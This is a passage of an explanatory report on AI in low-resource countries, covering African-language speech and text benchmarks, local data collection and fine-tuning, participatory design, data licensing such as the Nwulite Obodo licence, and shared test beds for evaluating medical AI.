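| Yoruba | 12.7 | 27.4 |
| Twi | 15.9 | 13.9 |
| Wolof | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Ewe | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The model improved greatly in Chichewa without getting larger. Its performance in Twi, Wolof and Ewe, all West African languages, stayed the same or got worse, probably because the extra text included little or nothing in those languages. In a model this small, improvement in one African language evidently doesn't carry over to all the others.

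Waiting for better models is hardest to justify for speech. Gemini 3.6 got more than half the words wrong on average in *AfriSwitch*, and the open model that covers over 1,600 languages had an error rate of 85% in Luganda. Newer models may do better, and error rates can fall quickly, as they did from Sahara V2 to V2.5. But a ministry that chose a model for its excellent written Yoruba could still end up with a phone line that misunderstands Yoruba speakers. All these speech results come from Africa, so they don't show how well the same systems handle, for example, Hindi mixed with English.

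Larger models have largely closed the gap on written exam questions in perhaps a few dozen languages. This has not been shown for speech or free conversation, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages don't appear in these benchmarks.

### Whether language keeps people from using AI

A gap in quality would matter more if it discouraged people from using AI at all. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, looked for this effect in data from 147 countries and economies. Using estimates from Microsoft, their employer, they found that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025 in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% in the others.

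Countries in the low-resource group also tend to be poorer. Adjusting for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population reduced the gap in AI use from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so these factors seem to account for most of it. The remaining gap is equal to about a fifth of AI use in the low-resource group.

The remaining 2.1 points are uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8. Two of the four methods gave intervals that just included zero. There were also few suitable comparison countries. After they were weighted to match the low-resource group on income and the other factors, they provided only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

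The adjustment also does not fully separate language from poverty, because it leaves out schooling and literacy, which affect both whether people use AI and which languages they can use it in. The study assigns each country a single language. It classes the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Chad as high-resource, although many people there speak little French, but classes Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso as low-resource. Such errors could well make a real effect look smaller, and other classifications gave similar or larger gaps.

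Misra and colleagues conclude that better training data are the only solution. Their study can't establish that, because they didn't measure how well AI worked in each language or ask people why they didn't use it. AI's rapid progress in written Swahili and Yoruba now allows a better test. If poor quality was limiting use, AI use should rise faster where those languages are common than in equally poor countries whose languages AI still handles less well.

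## Collecting local data and adapting a model

Suppose the tuberculosis software fails its local test in Malawi, finding only 70 of every 100 cases when it refers as many people as the laboratories can handle. Before the health ministry rejects it or pays for a new model, a radiologist can look again at the X-rays of the missed cases. If many of them are hard for the radiologist to read, the problem probably lies in how staff take the X-rays, and retraining the model would do little. If the X-rays are clear and show obvious disease, the problem is the model or its threshold.

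The possible remedies differ enormously in cost. This table starts with the one that is usually cheapest:

| Change | When it may help | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or instructions | Experts can't read the images either | Enough new images to check for an improvement |
| Recalibrated scores | The model ranks people well but flags too many or too few | A few hundred people with test results |
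| Added context | A language model lacks local facts | Local documents and a set of test questions |
| Fine-tuning | The model makes mistakes on clear local examples | Hundreds of patients, or roughly 50 hours of speech |
| A new model | No existing model does the job | Usually thousands of examples |

The first remedy can be simple, such as cleaning a lens or retaking a blurred photograph. Retaking unreadable pictures probably helped Google's eye-screening software do well in Tamil Nadu.

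Recalibration changes what a score means but leaves the model alone. If only the disease rate differs from the training data, the correction is simple:

local odds for a patient = original odds × (local odds of disease / odds of disease in the training data)

Suppose a model trained on hospital patients, 20% of whom had tuberculosis, gives someone a 50% chance of having it, which is odds of 1. In a village where 2% of people have it, the corrected odds are 1 × (2/98) / (20/80), or about 0.08, which is a 7.5% chance. This correction keeps people in the same order of predicted risk, so it can't improve the AUC. It could not have fixed the Oxford COVID-19 model in Hanoi, where the model ranked patients little better than at random.

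Giving a general language model the right documents may be enough to adapt it. Björkegren and Blumenstock describe TheTeacher.AI, a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone that resembles ChatGPT but follows the local curriculum and works on poor internet connections. At first, many teachers couldn't phrase questions that got useful answers, but some came to use it regularly to plan lessons. This is evidence that the adapted tool was usable, but not that pupils learned more.

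### How much data fine-tuning needs

The COVID-19 models in Vietnam showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred patients can help, but a study of speech recognition measured in more detail how the amount of data matters. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's speech model Whisper on different amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and tested each version on the same 1,000 recordings.

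| Hours of transcribed speech | Word error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 10.9% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% |
| About 1,400 | 7.1% |

The first 50 hours of speech cut the error rate by 32 percentage points, and the next 1,350 cut it by only 5. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that recording and transcribing an hour of speech costs at least $100 to $150. At that price, the first 50 hours would cost $5,000 to $7,500 and the next 1,350 would cost $135,000 to $202,500. Akera and colleagues did not train a model on any amount between 1 and 50 hours, so 20 hours might do nearly as well as 50.

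Error rates would probably be higher in everyday use, because the test recordings had little background noise and little variety in speakers. Other languages may also need more data. The same team's model for Kikuyu, spoken in Kenya, had an average error rate of 30.3% with 270 hours of data. That is much higher than the rates above, although error rates in different languages aren't strictly comparable, since one word may carry the meaning of several in another language.

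Akera and colleagues attribute much of the error to poor transcripts, which they found in 38.6% of the Kikuyu recordings with high error rates. But their automatic check also counted some very short sentences as poor transcripts, and it found no clear cause for nearly half of the failures. Poor transcripts are therefore one likely cause, but perhaps not the main one.

A team can draw a similar curve for its own language by fine-tuning on a quarter of its data, then half, then all of it. If the error rate still falls steeply between half and all of the data, more recordings are probably worth the money.

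### The new African speech collections

Most African languages have far less than 50 hours of transcribed speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of the field, found that the amount of available speech varied widely between languages. Kinyarwanda had the most, with over 22,000 hours, but these were YouTube recordings without transcripts.

Several large projects are trying to change this. The Gates Foundation supports African Next Voices, which aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 languages, according to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on its multilingual speech model. Universities in Kenya and South Africa lead the project with Data Science Nigeria, and *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents the South African part. Meta also supported new recordings in 11 African languages, including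 Serer and Urhobo. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which introduces a collection for Kenyan languages, lists 1,800 hours of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba in an earlier collection called NaijaVoices. Barker reported in *Africa's AI challenge* (October 2026) that Togo had asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations.

*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what such a collection can achieve. Google and five African partners, which kept ownership of the data, gathered more than 14,100 hours of speech in 27 languages, including studio recordings for building synthetic voices. Participants described pictures in their own words, usually at home or at work. Paid local experts transcribed about 2,340 hours in 19 languages. The researchers fine-tuned three speech models on each of the 19 languages and tested them on people whose voices were not in the training data.

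| Model | Average word error rate before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| MMS-1B-all | 51.2% | 42.3% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because words the model adds count as errors. The figures for MMS, a Meta model, understate its improvement because the first leaves out two languages it didn't support and the second includes them. On the 17 languages it already supported, its error rate fell to about 40%.

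For some languages, the choice of model mattered as much as the recordings. After fine-tuning on the same Malagasy speech, Gemma had an error rate of 23%, while Whisper's was 106%, mostly because it kept repeating a word. A team that tried only Whisper might have concluded that its data were useless.

The gains also carried over to other projects' recordings. Whisper's error rate fell from 128% to 68% on four languages from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. But fine-tuning can make a model worse at something it already did well. MMS's error rate rose from 36% to 42% on read sentences from FLEURS, which was part of its original training data. A team should therefore test a fine-tuned model on its old tasks as well as the new one.

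Even the lowest average error rate here, 42%, is too high for a health helpline, and Chichewa isn't among the 19 languages. The ministry would need its own recordings, preferably of people speaking freely on the phone. Many existing collections are recordings of people reading aloud, including eight of the 12 listed in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025).

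### Collecting data that match everyday use

Careless data collection can cause failures years later. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes uses such as health and farming. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Nearly all of them (92%) described at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused worse trouble later. Some took two or three years to surface, almost always after deployment.

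The most common kind of problem came from training a model on clean data and then using it in messy conditions. Eye-disease models failed on images with small specks of dust. In India, wind or rain could move a traffic camera slightly and stop a model from detecting violations. A few teams had prepared for this by adding noisy images to their training data.

Other failures happened because developers didn't know enough about the subject. One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and wildlife patrollers disputed its predictions. The data turned out to be missing most past attacks. The team might have discovered this before deployment if it had consulted the patrollers earlier.

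The researchers recruited people partly through personal contacts and relied on what those people reported, so the 92% is not a failure rate for AI projects. Ten of the 16 people in the United States also described failures caused by messy conditions, so the problem is not limited to poorer countries. The regions differed more clearly in problems with the partners who collected the data. Eight of the 14 people in Africa reported trouble from conflicting incentives or partners' limited understanding of data, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. A nurse with a full waiting room has little reason to retake a picture for a developer, so paying for the extra time may help as much as training.

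The X-rays used to train the tuberculosis software should come from the same kind of staff and machines as those in the local test. Staff should keep the bad images and note what went wrong with each, such as movement or a dirty plate. Diack and colleagues rejected 5.1% of their recordings for faults such as heavy background noise. Rejecting faulty recordings may be sensible for training, but not for a test set.

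Training labels need the same independent checks by local experts as the labels in a local test. In the Google collection, a second person checked more than 30% of the transcripts, and the two versions differed in 4.8% of characters.

Before training begins, the ministry should also set aside all the data from some clinics as a test set, to avoid the kind of shortcut that probably inflated the PlantVillage scores. A team that uses the test set to choose between versions of a model will need fresh data for the final test.

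Getting existing images can be just as hard. Yakubu, Anazodo and colleagues (2025), in *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa*, point out that private clinics own most of Africa's imaging equipment and that many places have no secure central storage. They propose competitions with prizes for the best-documented datasets instead of the best models. The idea is promising because it rewards work that usually brings little recognition, but it is still a proposal.

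### Finding the poorest people in Togo

Sometimes there is no suitable model to adapt. When Togo's government wanted to send COVID-19 aid to poor people in rural areas in 2020, it had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues built a new model, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

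They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. A survey team then phoned people there and asked about their living conditions. The researchers matched 8,915 people's answers to phone companies' records and trained a model to recognise the patterns of phone use that went with poverty. The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in these areas, so they calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss:

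| How the government chooses recipients | Share of the poorest missed |
|---|---:|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% |
| The poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| The poorest cantons | 67% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% |
| At random | 70% |
| Informal workers, the programme's original rule | 78% |

The model would reach 47% of the poorest people, compared with 39% if the government chose recipients by prefecture. That is a real improvement for a programme that had to start quickly, though the model would still miss more than half of the poorest.

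In a simulation of a nationwide programme, the phone method missed 50% of the poorest, while a register based on a well-calibrated household questionnaire would have missed 37%. Paying all agricultural workers would have missed 48%. Machine learning was most useful where nearly everyone did similar work and lived in similarly poor places.

The 53% also leaves out people without phones, who couldn't receive the money. In an earlier survey, only 33% of women in rural areas owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. The researchers also had to estimate who was poor from a short list of household characteristics, which captured only about half of the variation in consumption.

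Local data can go out of date quickly. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10–14%, nearly eliminating the advantage over choosing recipients by area. People may also change their behaviour to qualify. In a Kenyan study that Björkegren and Blumenstock describe, people adjusted how they used their smartphones once they learned what an algorithm rewarded. A government that wanted to use the method every year would have to keep paying for new surveys.

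### Dating pregnancies in Zambia

Researchers in North Carolina and Zambia developed an ultrasound tool that estimates the length of a pregnancy, using a model trained on scans from both places. Normally, a trained sonographer makes this estimate by finding and measuring parts of the fetus, such as the head and thigh bone. With this tool, a midwife instead sweeps a cheap handheld probe across the woman's belly along set lines, and the model makes the estimate from the video.

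UNC's *AI-enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* (2024) reports that novices could use the tool after one day of training and without an internet connection. In a study of 400 women in both countries, its estimates were off by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for expert sonographers using high-end machines (Medical Xpress, 2024). The tool's estimates were within a week of the right answer for 90.7% of women, and the experts' for 92.5%. The researchers don't recommend it after 37 weeks, so it won't help women who first come to a clinic very late in pregnancy.

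The study compared the tool with human experts, not with a version trained only on American scans, so we can't tell from it how much the Zambian scans helped. The scanning procedure may matter more than local data. In *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022) trained a Google model only on sweeps by sonographers, then tested it on sweeps by Zambian novices with eight hours of training. With the cheap probe, the model's average error was 5.0 days, against 4.7 for sonographers taking standard measurements. That comparison included only 56 women, so the model's true disadvantage could be as large as 1.7 days. Cutting the procedure from six sweeps to two raised the error by only 0.1 days, which suggests that developers can sometimes make the task easier for staff with almost no loss of accuracy.

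The US Food and Drug Administration approved the North Carolina and Zambian team's tool in March 2026. Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*, describe a trial run in six antenatal clinics in Zambia's Lusaka Province. They are measuring whether patients and staff accept the tool and whether it fits into ordinary visits, but not whether it makes births safer.

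There is little evidence from other poor settings. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* cites an earlier review in which only one of 17 studies of AI pregnancy dating came from an LMIC. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a planned test of a different system on 969 women in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, which should help fill this gap.

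### What synthetic data can add

Synthetic data, which are examples generated by software, can supplement a small collection of real ones. DeRenzi and colleagues had language models write short sentences in ten African languages, and native speakers found most of the sentences fairly readable in eight of the languages. For Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa, the team then used synthetic voices to read the sentences aloud. This cost less than 1% as much as recording people, excluding set-up costs such as building the voices.

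In Hausa, a model trained on 250 hours of real data and 250 hours of synthetic data did as well as one trained on 500 hours of real data. At the price above, that would save at least $25,000. The gains were smaller where real data were scarcer. In Chichewa, the error rate fell by about 6.5% in relative terms, which would take a rate of 40% to about 37%. In Dholuo, results improved on some tests but not others.

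The synthetic voices were also all male, because the researchers had built them from recordings of men reading the Bible. A system trained on too many of these voices might understand women less well.

Developers can usefully use software to imitate conditions they already understand. Akera and colleagues converted 5% of their training recordings to telephone quality. Similarly, a developer could blur clear X-rays to prepare a model for images blurred by shaky hands.

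But software can't generate a pattern that nobody has recorded or described. Suppose a developer has X-rays only from people without HIV. A generator trained on them could produce a million more, but none would reliably show how tuberculosis looks in someone with HIV. Testing on these synthetic X-rays would hide the problem, because the test would have the same gap as the training data. *Why SA needs locally representative datasets to train diagnostic AI* (Bentley, 2025) recommends synthetic data for South African healthcare, but says that developers must still test their systems on real patients. The ministry would have to collect X-rays from Malawians with HIV before software could help produce more like them.

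## Involving affected people in design

Before the ministry can collect X-rays from Malawians with HIV, it has to ask for their consent. By then, somebody else has usually decided what to build and why. Participation goes further than consent, because the people whom a system will affect help to make those earlier decisions. For the tuberculosis software, five decisions matter most:

| Decision | Who should take part | When |
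|---|---|---|
| Which problem to solve | Patients, people who gave up on treatment, nurses, district officials | Before anyone has chosen AI |
| What counts as success | Patients, nurses, laboratory staff | Before the accuracy test |
| Which data the project may use | The people in the records, including people with HIV | Before collection, and again before any new use |
| Which errors are tolerable | Patients, nurses, laboratory staff, officials who pay for tests | Before setting the threshold |
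| When to stop | Nurses, patients' representatives, officials | Before the first clinic uses the software, then at fixed reviews |

The first decision, whether to build software at all, limits all the others. If patients say they give up because laboratory results take a week, the ministry might do better to pay for motorcycle couriers than for software. A developer who arrives with a finished model is unlikely to hear that.

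For a crop-disease app, the people to involve would be farmers, who may object to the use of data that a developer considers harmless. Okorie and Omino (2025) note in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that data for farming AI sometimes include the boundaries of people's land. Farmers worry that outsiders who learn the location and size of a plot may try to take it.

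Discussions about errors go better when people have local figures, like the test results that persuaded staff in Manila to accept a higher threshold. A rule for stopping use of the software also needs a figure. For example, the ministry and the clinics could agree to suspend the software if, for three months in a row, clinics using it start fewer people on treatment than clinics still waiting for it.

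### Being consulted and being able to refuse

The easiest way to tell consultation from real influence is to ask what happens when participants say no. If a ministry can hear a patients' group's objections and go ahead anyway, it has only consulted the group, whereas a group that can keep its members' X-rays out of the training data has a veto over their use.

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning, described a ladder of participation that ran from token involvement to control by citizens. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) apply to AI her criticism that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim to have considered everybody while only some people benefit.

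Consultation is still worthwhile, because a one-day workshop with nurses is cheap and may reveal that the X-ray room has no power on Thursdays. But giving participants a veto can go too far. Twenty patients at a workshop have no obvious right to block tuberculosis screening for a whole country, and Birhane and colleagues argue that participation exercises can't replace democratic institutions. A reasonable division of authority would let people decide about their own records and let clinics suspend the software locally, while the ministry answers to the public for the national programme.

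### Masakhane's volunteers

Masakhane is a network of people who build language technology for African languages. Its early work on translation is probably the best-documented case of participation in this field. According to *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper by its members, the network began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning meeting. In 2018, African institutions accounted for only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at the five main language-technology conferences.

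Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, divide translation research into writing texts, translating them, choosing what goes into a dataset, training the model and checking its output. In earlier work on small languages, the people choosing the data and checking the results often couldn't read the language. Masakhane wanted speakers of each language to do all of these jobs.

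It required no qualifications and assigned no fixed roles. Somebody who joined because they wanted school materials in their own language could follow a tutorial, train a model on a free computing service and get help from a more experienced member. Members met weekly by video, voted on the agenda and published notes for anyone who missed a meeting. Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined.

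Thirty-three members trained and published 46 translation models with test scores, choosing the languages they cared about most. The models covered translation from English into 39 African languages and a few other language pairs. Members also found text that outsiders would have struggled to get. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped a developer obtain its multilingual records, which were public but hard to extract from internal systems.

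Most of the models were trained on religious texts, and the automatic scores came from tests on more religious texts. Eleven volunteers who spoke the languages also corrected the models' translations of a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, and the researchers measured how closely each translation matched its corrected version. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Language | Automatic score, mostly religious text | After correction, COVID-19 survey | After correction, TED talks |
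|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The Dendi volunteer rewrote almost everything, so the model was useless for a health survey despite its score of 22. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the automatic score generally overstated quality, with Yoruba the exception. Their figures are more mixed, since Swahili also scored higher after correction and Shona stayed about the same. Comparing a translation with its corrected version is also a lenient test, because the person correcting it tends to keep any acceptable wording.

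Most of these results depend on one volunteer per language. The very high Yoruba score could reflect an excellent translation or a lenient volunteer. The Igbo volunteer had to choose one dialect when the model mixed several, which probably lowered the score. Two people corrected the Hausa survey, and their average scores were nearly the same, though they agreed only moderately about individual sentences.

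Masakhane has since become a funded organisation. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of nearly $5 million over 40 months. In 2026 Masakhane's African Languages Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications for grants of up to $250,000 each, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). This money lets projects pay people for work that volunteers once did. The Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm are partners in the grant programme, and Microsoft's and Google's products would improve with better African-language data.

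### Eight principles for clinical tools

In a clinic, nobody can join and leave a project as freely as Masakhane's volunteers did. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, propose eight principles for AI that clinicians will use in poorly resourced places:

1. Start from a problem in patient care, and compare AI with other ways of solving it.
2. Study the people, equipment and routines around the tool.
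3. Choose a task that suits the information clinics have, which may be only basic laboratory tests and patient notes.
4. Make the tool available on a phone, where possible without an internet connection.
5. Check that clinicians make better decisions with it than without it.
6. Count the time it takes.
7. Explain its advice in terms that clinicians can understand.
8. Recommend only what the clinic can do.

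The last principle rules out some accurate tools. Susanto and colleagues mention a model that distinguishes two kinds of stroke well enough to decide who needs an air ambulance, but the model would make almost no difference in a region without helicopters. They suggest a quick check of the first and last principles on paper before building anything. Malawi's ministry would ask whether missed tuberculosis is the main problem and whether clinics have enough sputum tests for the people the software flags.

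The team applied the principles to heart-disease risk in Indonesia, where primary care doctors have little access to specialists. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people about how doctors assess risk, and used the answers to design a prototype. They report that the prototype saved time and improved doctors' risk assessments and prescribing of statins, which lower cholesterol. But they have not yet shown that it works in everyday care, and it covers only one disease in one country.

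The principles are also mostly about clinicians. They describe patients as people to whom a doctor explains the result, and none of the eight gives patients or clinicians the power to stop a project. A patient might have raised a concern that doctors didn't, such as the cost of taking a statin for life.

### Whether participation improves results

There is very little evidence that involving affected people in design makes AI more accurate, more widely used or more trusted. None of the studies here compared a system designed with affected people to a similar one designed without them.

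The evidence for involving affected people is strongest on accuracy. Masakhane's speakers found failures that the automatic scores did not reveal, and Indian wildlife patrollers were right to doubt a poaching model built on incomplete data. Local people can therefore detect errors, but correcting them may still take more data or a better model.

The evidence on uptake is mainly accounts of small fixes. Thai nurses reported long waits and wasted journeys, and Google changed its rule for rejected images. The Indonesian prototype did well, but nobody tested a version designed without the interviews. Research on translating Swahili and Hausa grew steeply after 2018, and *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) notes that this coincided with Masakhane's start. Interest in the whole field was also rising then, so Masakhane may have caused only part of the growth.

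There is almost no evidence on trust. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of the Masakhane members who answered said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. That percentage matches 32 of 37 people, and the earlier Masakhane paper reports 37 respondents, so the survey probably leaves out more than nine in ten members. It also measures whether members liked the network, which is little evidence of whether Yoruba speakers trust its translations.

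Birhane and colleagues reply that the benefits, such as new skills and a sense of control, are real but gradual, and that cost-benefit analysis misses them. That may be true of empowerment, but accuracy and uptake are easy enough to measure. The ministry could test its Chichewa phone line with 100 questions written by the developer's staff and another 100 written by a group of nurses and patients, then count the dangerous answers each set reveals. If the second set reveals no more than the first, participation hasn't improved the test, though callers may still deserve a say in a service that affects their health.

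### The case against participation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing". They point out that machine learning already depends on millions of people who never agreed to take part or got paid. Internet users label pictures when they prove they aren't robots, and behind some apps that claim to use AI, people type in the contents of receipts. Inviting such people to a workshop doesn't change who owns the product. Masakhane's volunteers corrected 707 translations in ten days. At five minutes each, that would be about 59 hours of skilled, unpaid work, and any company can use the results.

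Participation can also make a decision already made look legitimate. The developer usually chooses whom to invite, what they may discuss and when the discussion ends, then cites the workshop as evidence of local support. Sloane and colleagues describe city planning workshops that became a performance once permits depended on holding them. Birhane and colleagues give an example from the 1920s, when Britain governed its African colonies partly through local chiefs and used their authority to make its own rules seem legitimate. They add that the people left out of such exercises are typically the worst off, including those who can't read well or can't spare the time.

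The most serious objection to participation is that it supplies data to distant companies. Critics of data colonialism compare this to the colonial trade in raw materials, where the profitable processing happened elsewhere. Okorie and Omino illustrate the objection with a story based on their conversations with African researchers. In the story, four friends build a dataset in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it without restrictions. A large technology company then uses it to make a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford.

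The story is illustrative, and its conclusion depends heavily on the price of the company's tool. If the company had released the tool for free, the speakers might have gained more than the company did. The dataset also remains available to everyone even after the company copies it. But the friends would still struggle to compete, because a company with more computing power can release a product while they are still applying for grants. The usual licence terms don't prevent this. Masakhane, for example, released much of its data under a licence that requires users only to credit the source.

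Some communities have therefore refused to share their data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They kept the data from outside companies because they wanted Māori people to build the technology and benefit from it. But New Zealand is a rich country, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation, backed the project. A village in Malawi would find it much harder to refuse a funder.

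### Pay, ownership and withdrawal

Sloane and colleagues recommend treating participation as work that people consent to, can opt out of and are paid for. Paying them needn't cost much. If the ministry held six meetings with 20 people and gave each person $20 per meeting for time and transport, it would spend $2,400, about half the lowest estimate for recording and transcribing 50 hours of speech. It should pay people whether they approve or object, since somebody who needs the money may otherwise keep quiet. Payment alone doesn't give people a say over what happens to the data.

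Ownership can provide that, as when the African partners in Google's large speech collection kept ownership of the data. But an organisation that owns recordings may not represent the people who speak on them. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* reports that Omino, speaking at a 2025 conference session, distinguished the communities that preserve a language from those that create datasets in it. Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a study of African language projects including Masakhane, similarly finds that communities often have conflicting interests in data. A university may want publications, a start-up may want exclusive access and a speaker may want a phone line that recognises her mother's speech. Shared ownership needs a way to settle these disputes, such as a board on which speakers hold a fixed share of the votes.

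A right to withdraw is much harder to honour once training begins. Before then, the ministry can simply delete the person's X-ray. Afterwards, it would have to retrain the model to remove the X-ray's influence, and it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. To find the right X-ray, it also needs a code linking each one to a person, which makes the data less anonymous. A fair consent form would give the last date for complete withdrawal and explain what deletion can achieve after that.

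### A licence with different terms for rich countries

Okorie, Omino and other researchers developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence in 2024 to keep African data open while getting something back from wealthier users. Users in any country below the World Bank's high-income line can use the data without giving anything in return, if they credit the source and share adapted versions under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit before they start. The community that supplied the data chooses the benefit, which could be money, computing power or a role in building the product.

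*NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026), a largely sympathetic analysis for the Mozilla Foundation, reports that only one dataset used the licence as of April 2026. The dataset contains recordings of Dholuo, which about 5 million people in Kenya speak. The people who helped create it chose the licence after a series of workshops, so they controlled at least one decision. With a single dataset, it's too early to say whether companies will provide the benefit, ignore the terms or use other data.

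Dividing users by country income produces awkward results. China is below the high-income line, so its largest AI companies owe nothing, while a Kenyan doctoral student at a German university probably owes something. Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, has written a related licence that instead separates Africa from the rest of the world.

Even the licence's effect on African companies is unclear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data, but only outside Africa and other developing countries. On that reading, a Kenyan start-up couldn't sell a Dholuo app in Kenya, which seems to defeat much of the licence's purpose. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up would be wise to get the dataset's owner to confirm in writing what it may sell.

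Licences are also hard to enforce. A community may never find out that a company trained a model on its recordings, and few communities could afford a lawsuit abroad. Okorie and Omino acknowledge a long-running debate about whether anyone holds rights in such datasets that could be licensed.

Restrictive terms also make work for honest users. Suppose a French university wants to train one speech model on 30 African languages and must negotiate a separate benefit for each. If each agreement takes 20 hours, that is 600 hours of work before training starts, and the university might drop the smallest languages. Restrictive terms also make datasets harder to combine. Some Ugandan data from a Masakhane project carry a different licence which, like the Dholuo one, requires adapted versions to keep its own terms. A researcher who merged these data with the Dholuo recordings probably couldn't publish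 the result without breaking one of the licences.

Tarkowski sees some of this friction as useful because it forces users to contact the community. That argument is fair for a company planning a commercial product, but weaker for a student checking whether an existing system works in Dholuo. A community could reduce the friction by asking for little or nothing from academic researchers and publishing a standard price for companies.

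Many communities cannot choose how to license their data, because funders often require them to release it without restrictions. Funders could instead offer dataset creators a choice of several licences and pay for the advice they need to understand them. At workshops, Okorie found that many African language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding the terms.

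## Building shared test beds

A test bed is a standing facility with local data, equipment and rules where developers can test AI systems under realistic conditions. It allows a community to let a company test a model on the community's data without handing the data over. The company sends its model to the test bed and gets back only the scores.

A test bed also saves governments from repeating each other's work. Testing tuberculosis software on 4,600 Malawians would cost about $60,000 in sputum tests, at WHO's planning figure of $13 each. If Malawi, Zambia, Mozambique and Tanzania each ran the same test, they would spend about $240,000 in total, and each would need its own statisticians. After the next software update, any country that hadn't kept its X-rays and laboratory results in usable form would have to repeat the whole test.

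Each country would still need some data of its own, because thresholds don't transfer reliably between countries. But much of the work needs doing only once. Qin and colleagues ran 12 products on X-rays from the same 774 South Africans, so adding a product required no new patients. A test bed stays open to new products, unlike a research project, which ends with a paper.

Small developers probably gain the most from shared test beds. A large company can pay hospitals in several countries for access to records, but a start-up in Malawi might spend months negotiating with one hospital and end up with results from only that hospital.

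### How a test bed runs

1. The developer submits one fixed version of the model, with its threshold and a list of the datasets used in training. Staff check that none of the test patients appear in those datasets.
2. Each hospital or clinic that holds test data runs an encrypted copy of the model on its own computer, cut off from the internet. The developer never sees the records, and the hospital can't easily copy the model.
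3. A scoring program at each site compares the model's answers with the laboratory results. It counts the cases found, the cases missed and the false alarms, for everybody and for groups such as people with HIV.
4. A central team adds up the counts and publishes the results by site and by group, with the version number and the dates of the data.
5. When the developer updates the model, the team tests the new version on the same data before any clinic installs it.

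Sensitivity and specificity are easy to combine across sites because they come from simple counts. AUC is harder because it compares every case with every non-case, including pairs from different sites, and no single site has the data for both halves of such a pair. Averaging the sites' AUCs leaves those pairs out, which can change the result. The later Indian eye model, for example, had a higher AUC for clinic and home patients together than for either group alone. Sites can account for the cross-site pairs by also reporting how many cases and non-cases fell into each band of scores.

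Even a count of patients can reveal private information. If a village clinic reports one patient with both HIV and tuberculosis, people nearby may guess who the patient is. Two clinics can hide their counts by agreeing on a random number, say 57. If the first clinic has 2 such patients, it adds 57 and reports 59. If the second has 3, it subtracts 57 and reports −54. The central team adds the two reports and gets the right total, 5, without learning either clinic's count.

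### What India's BODH platform does so far

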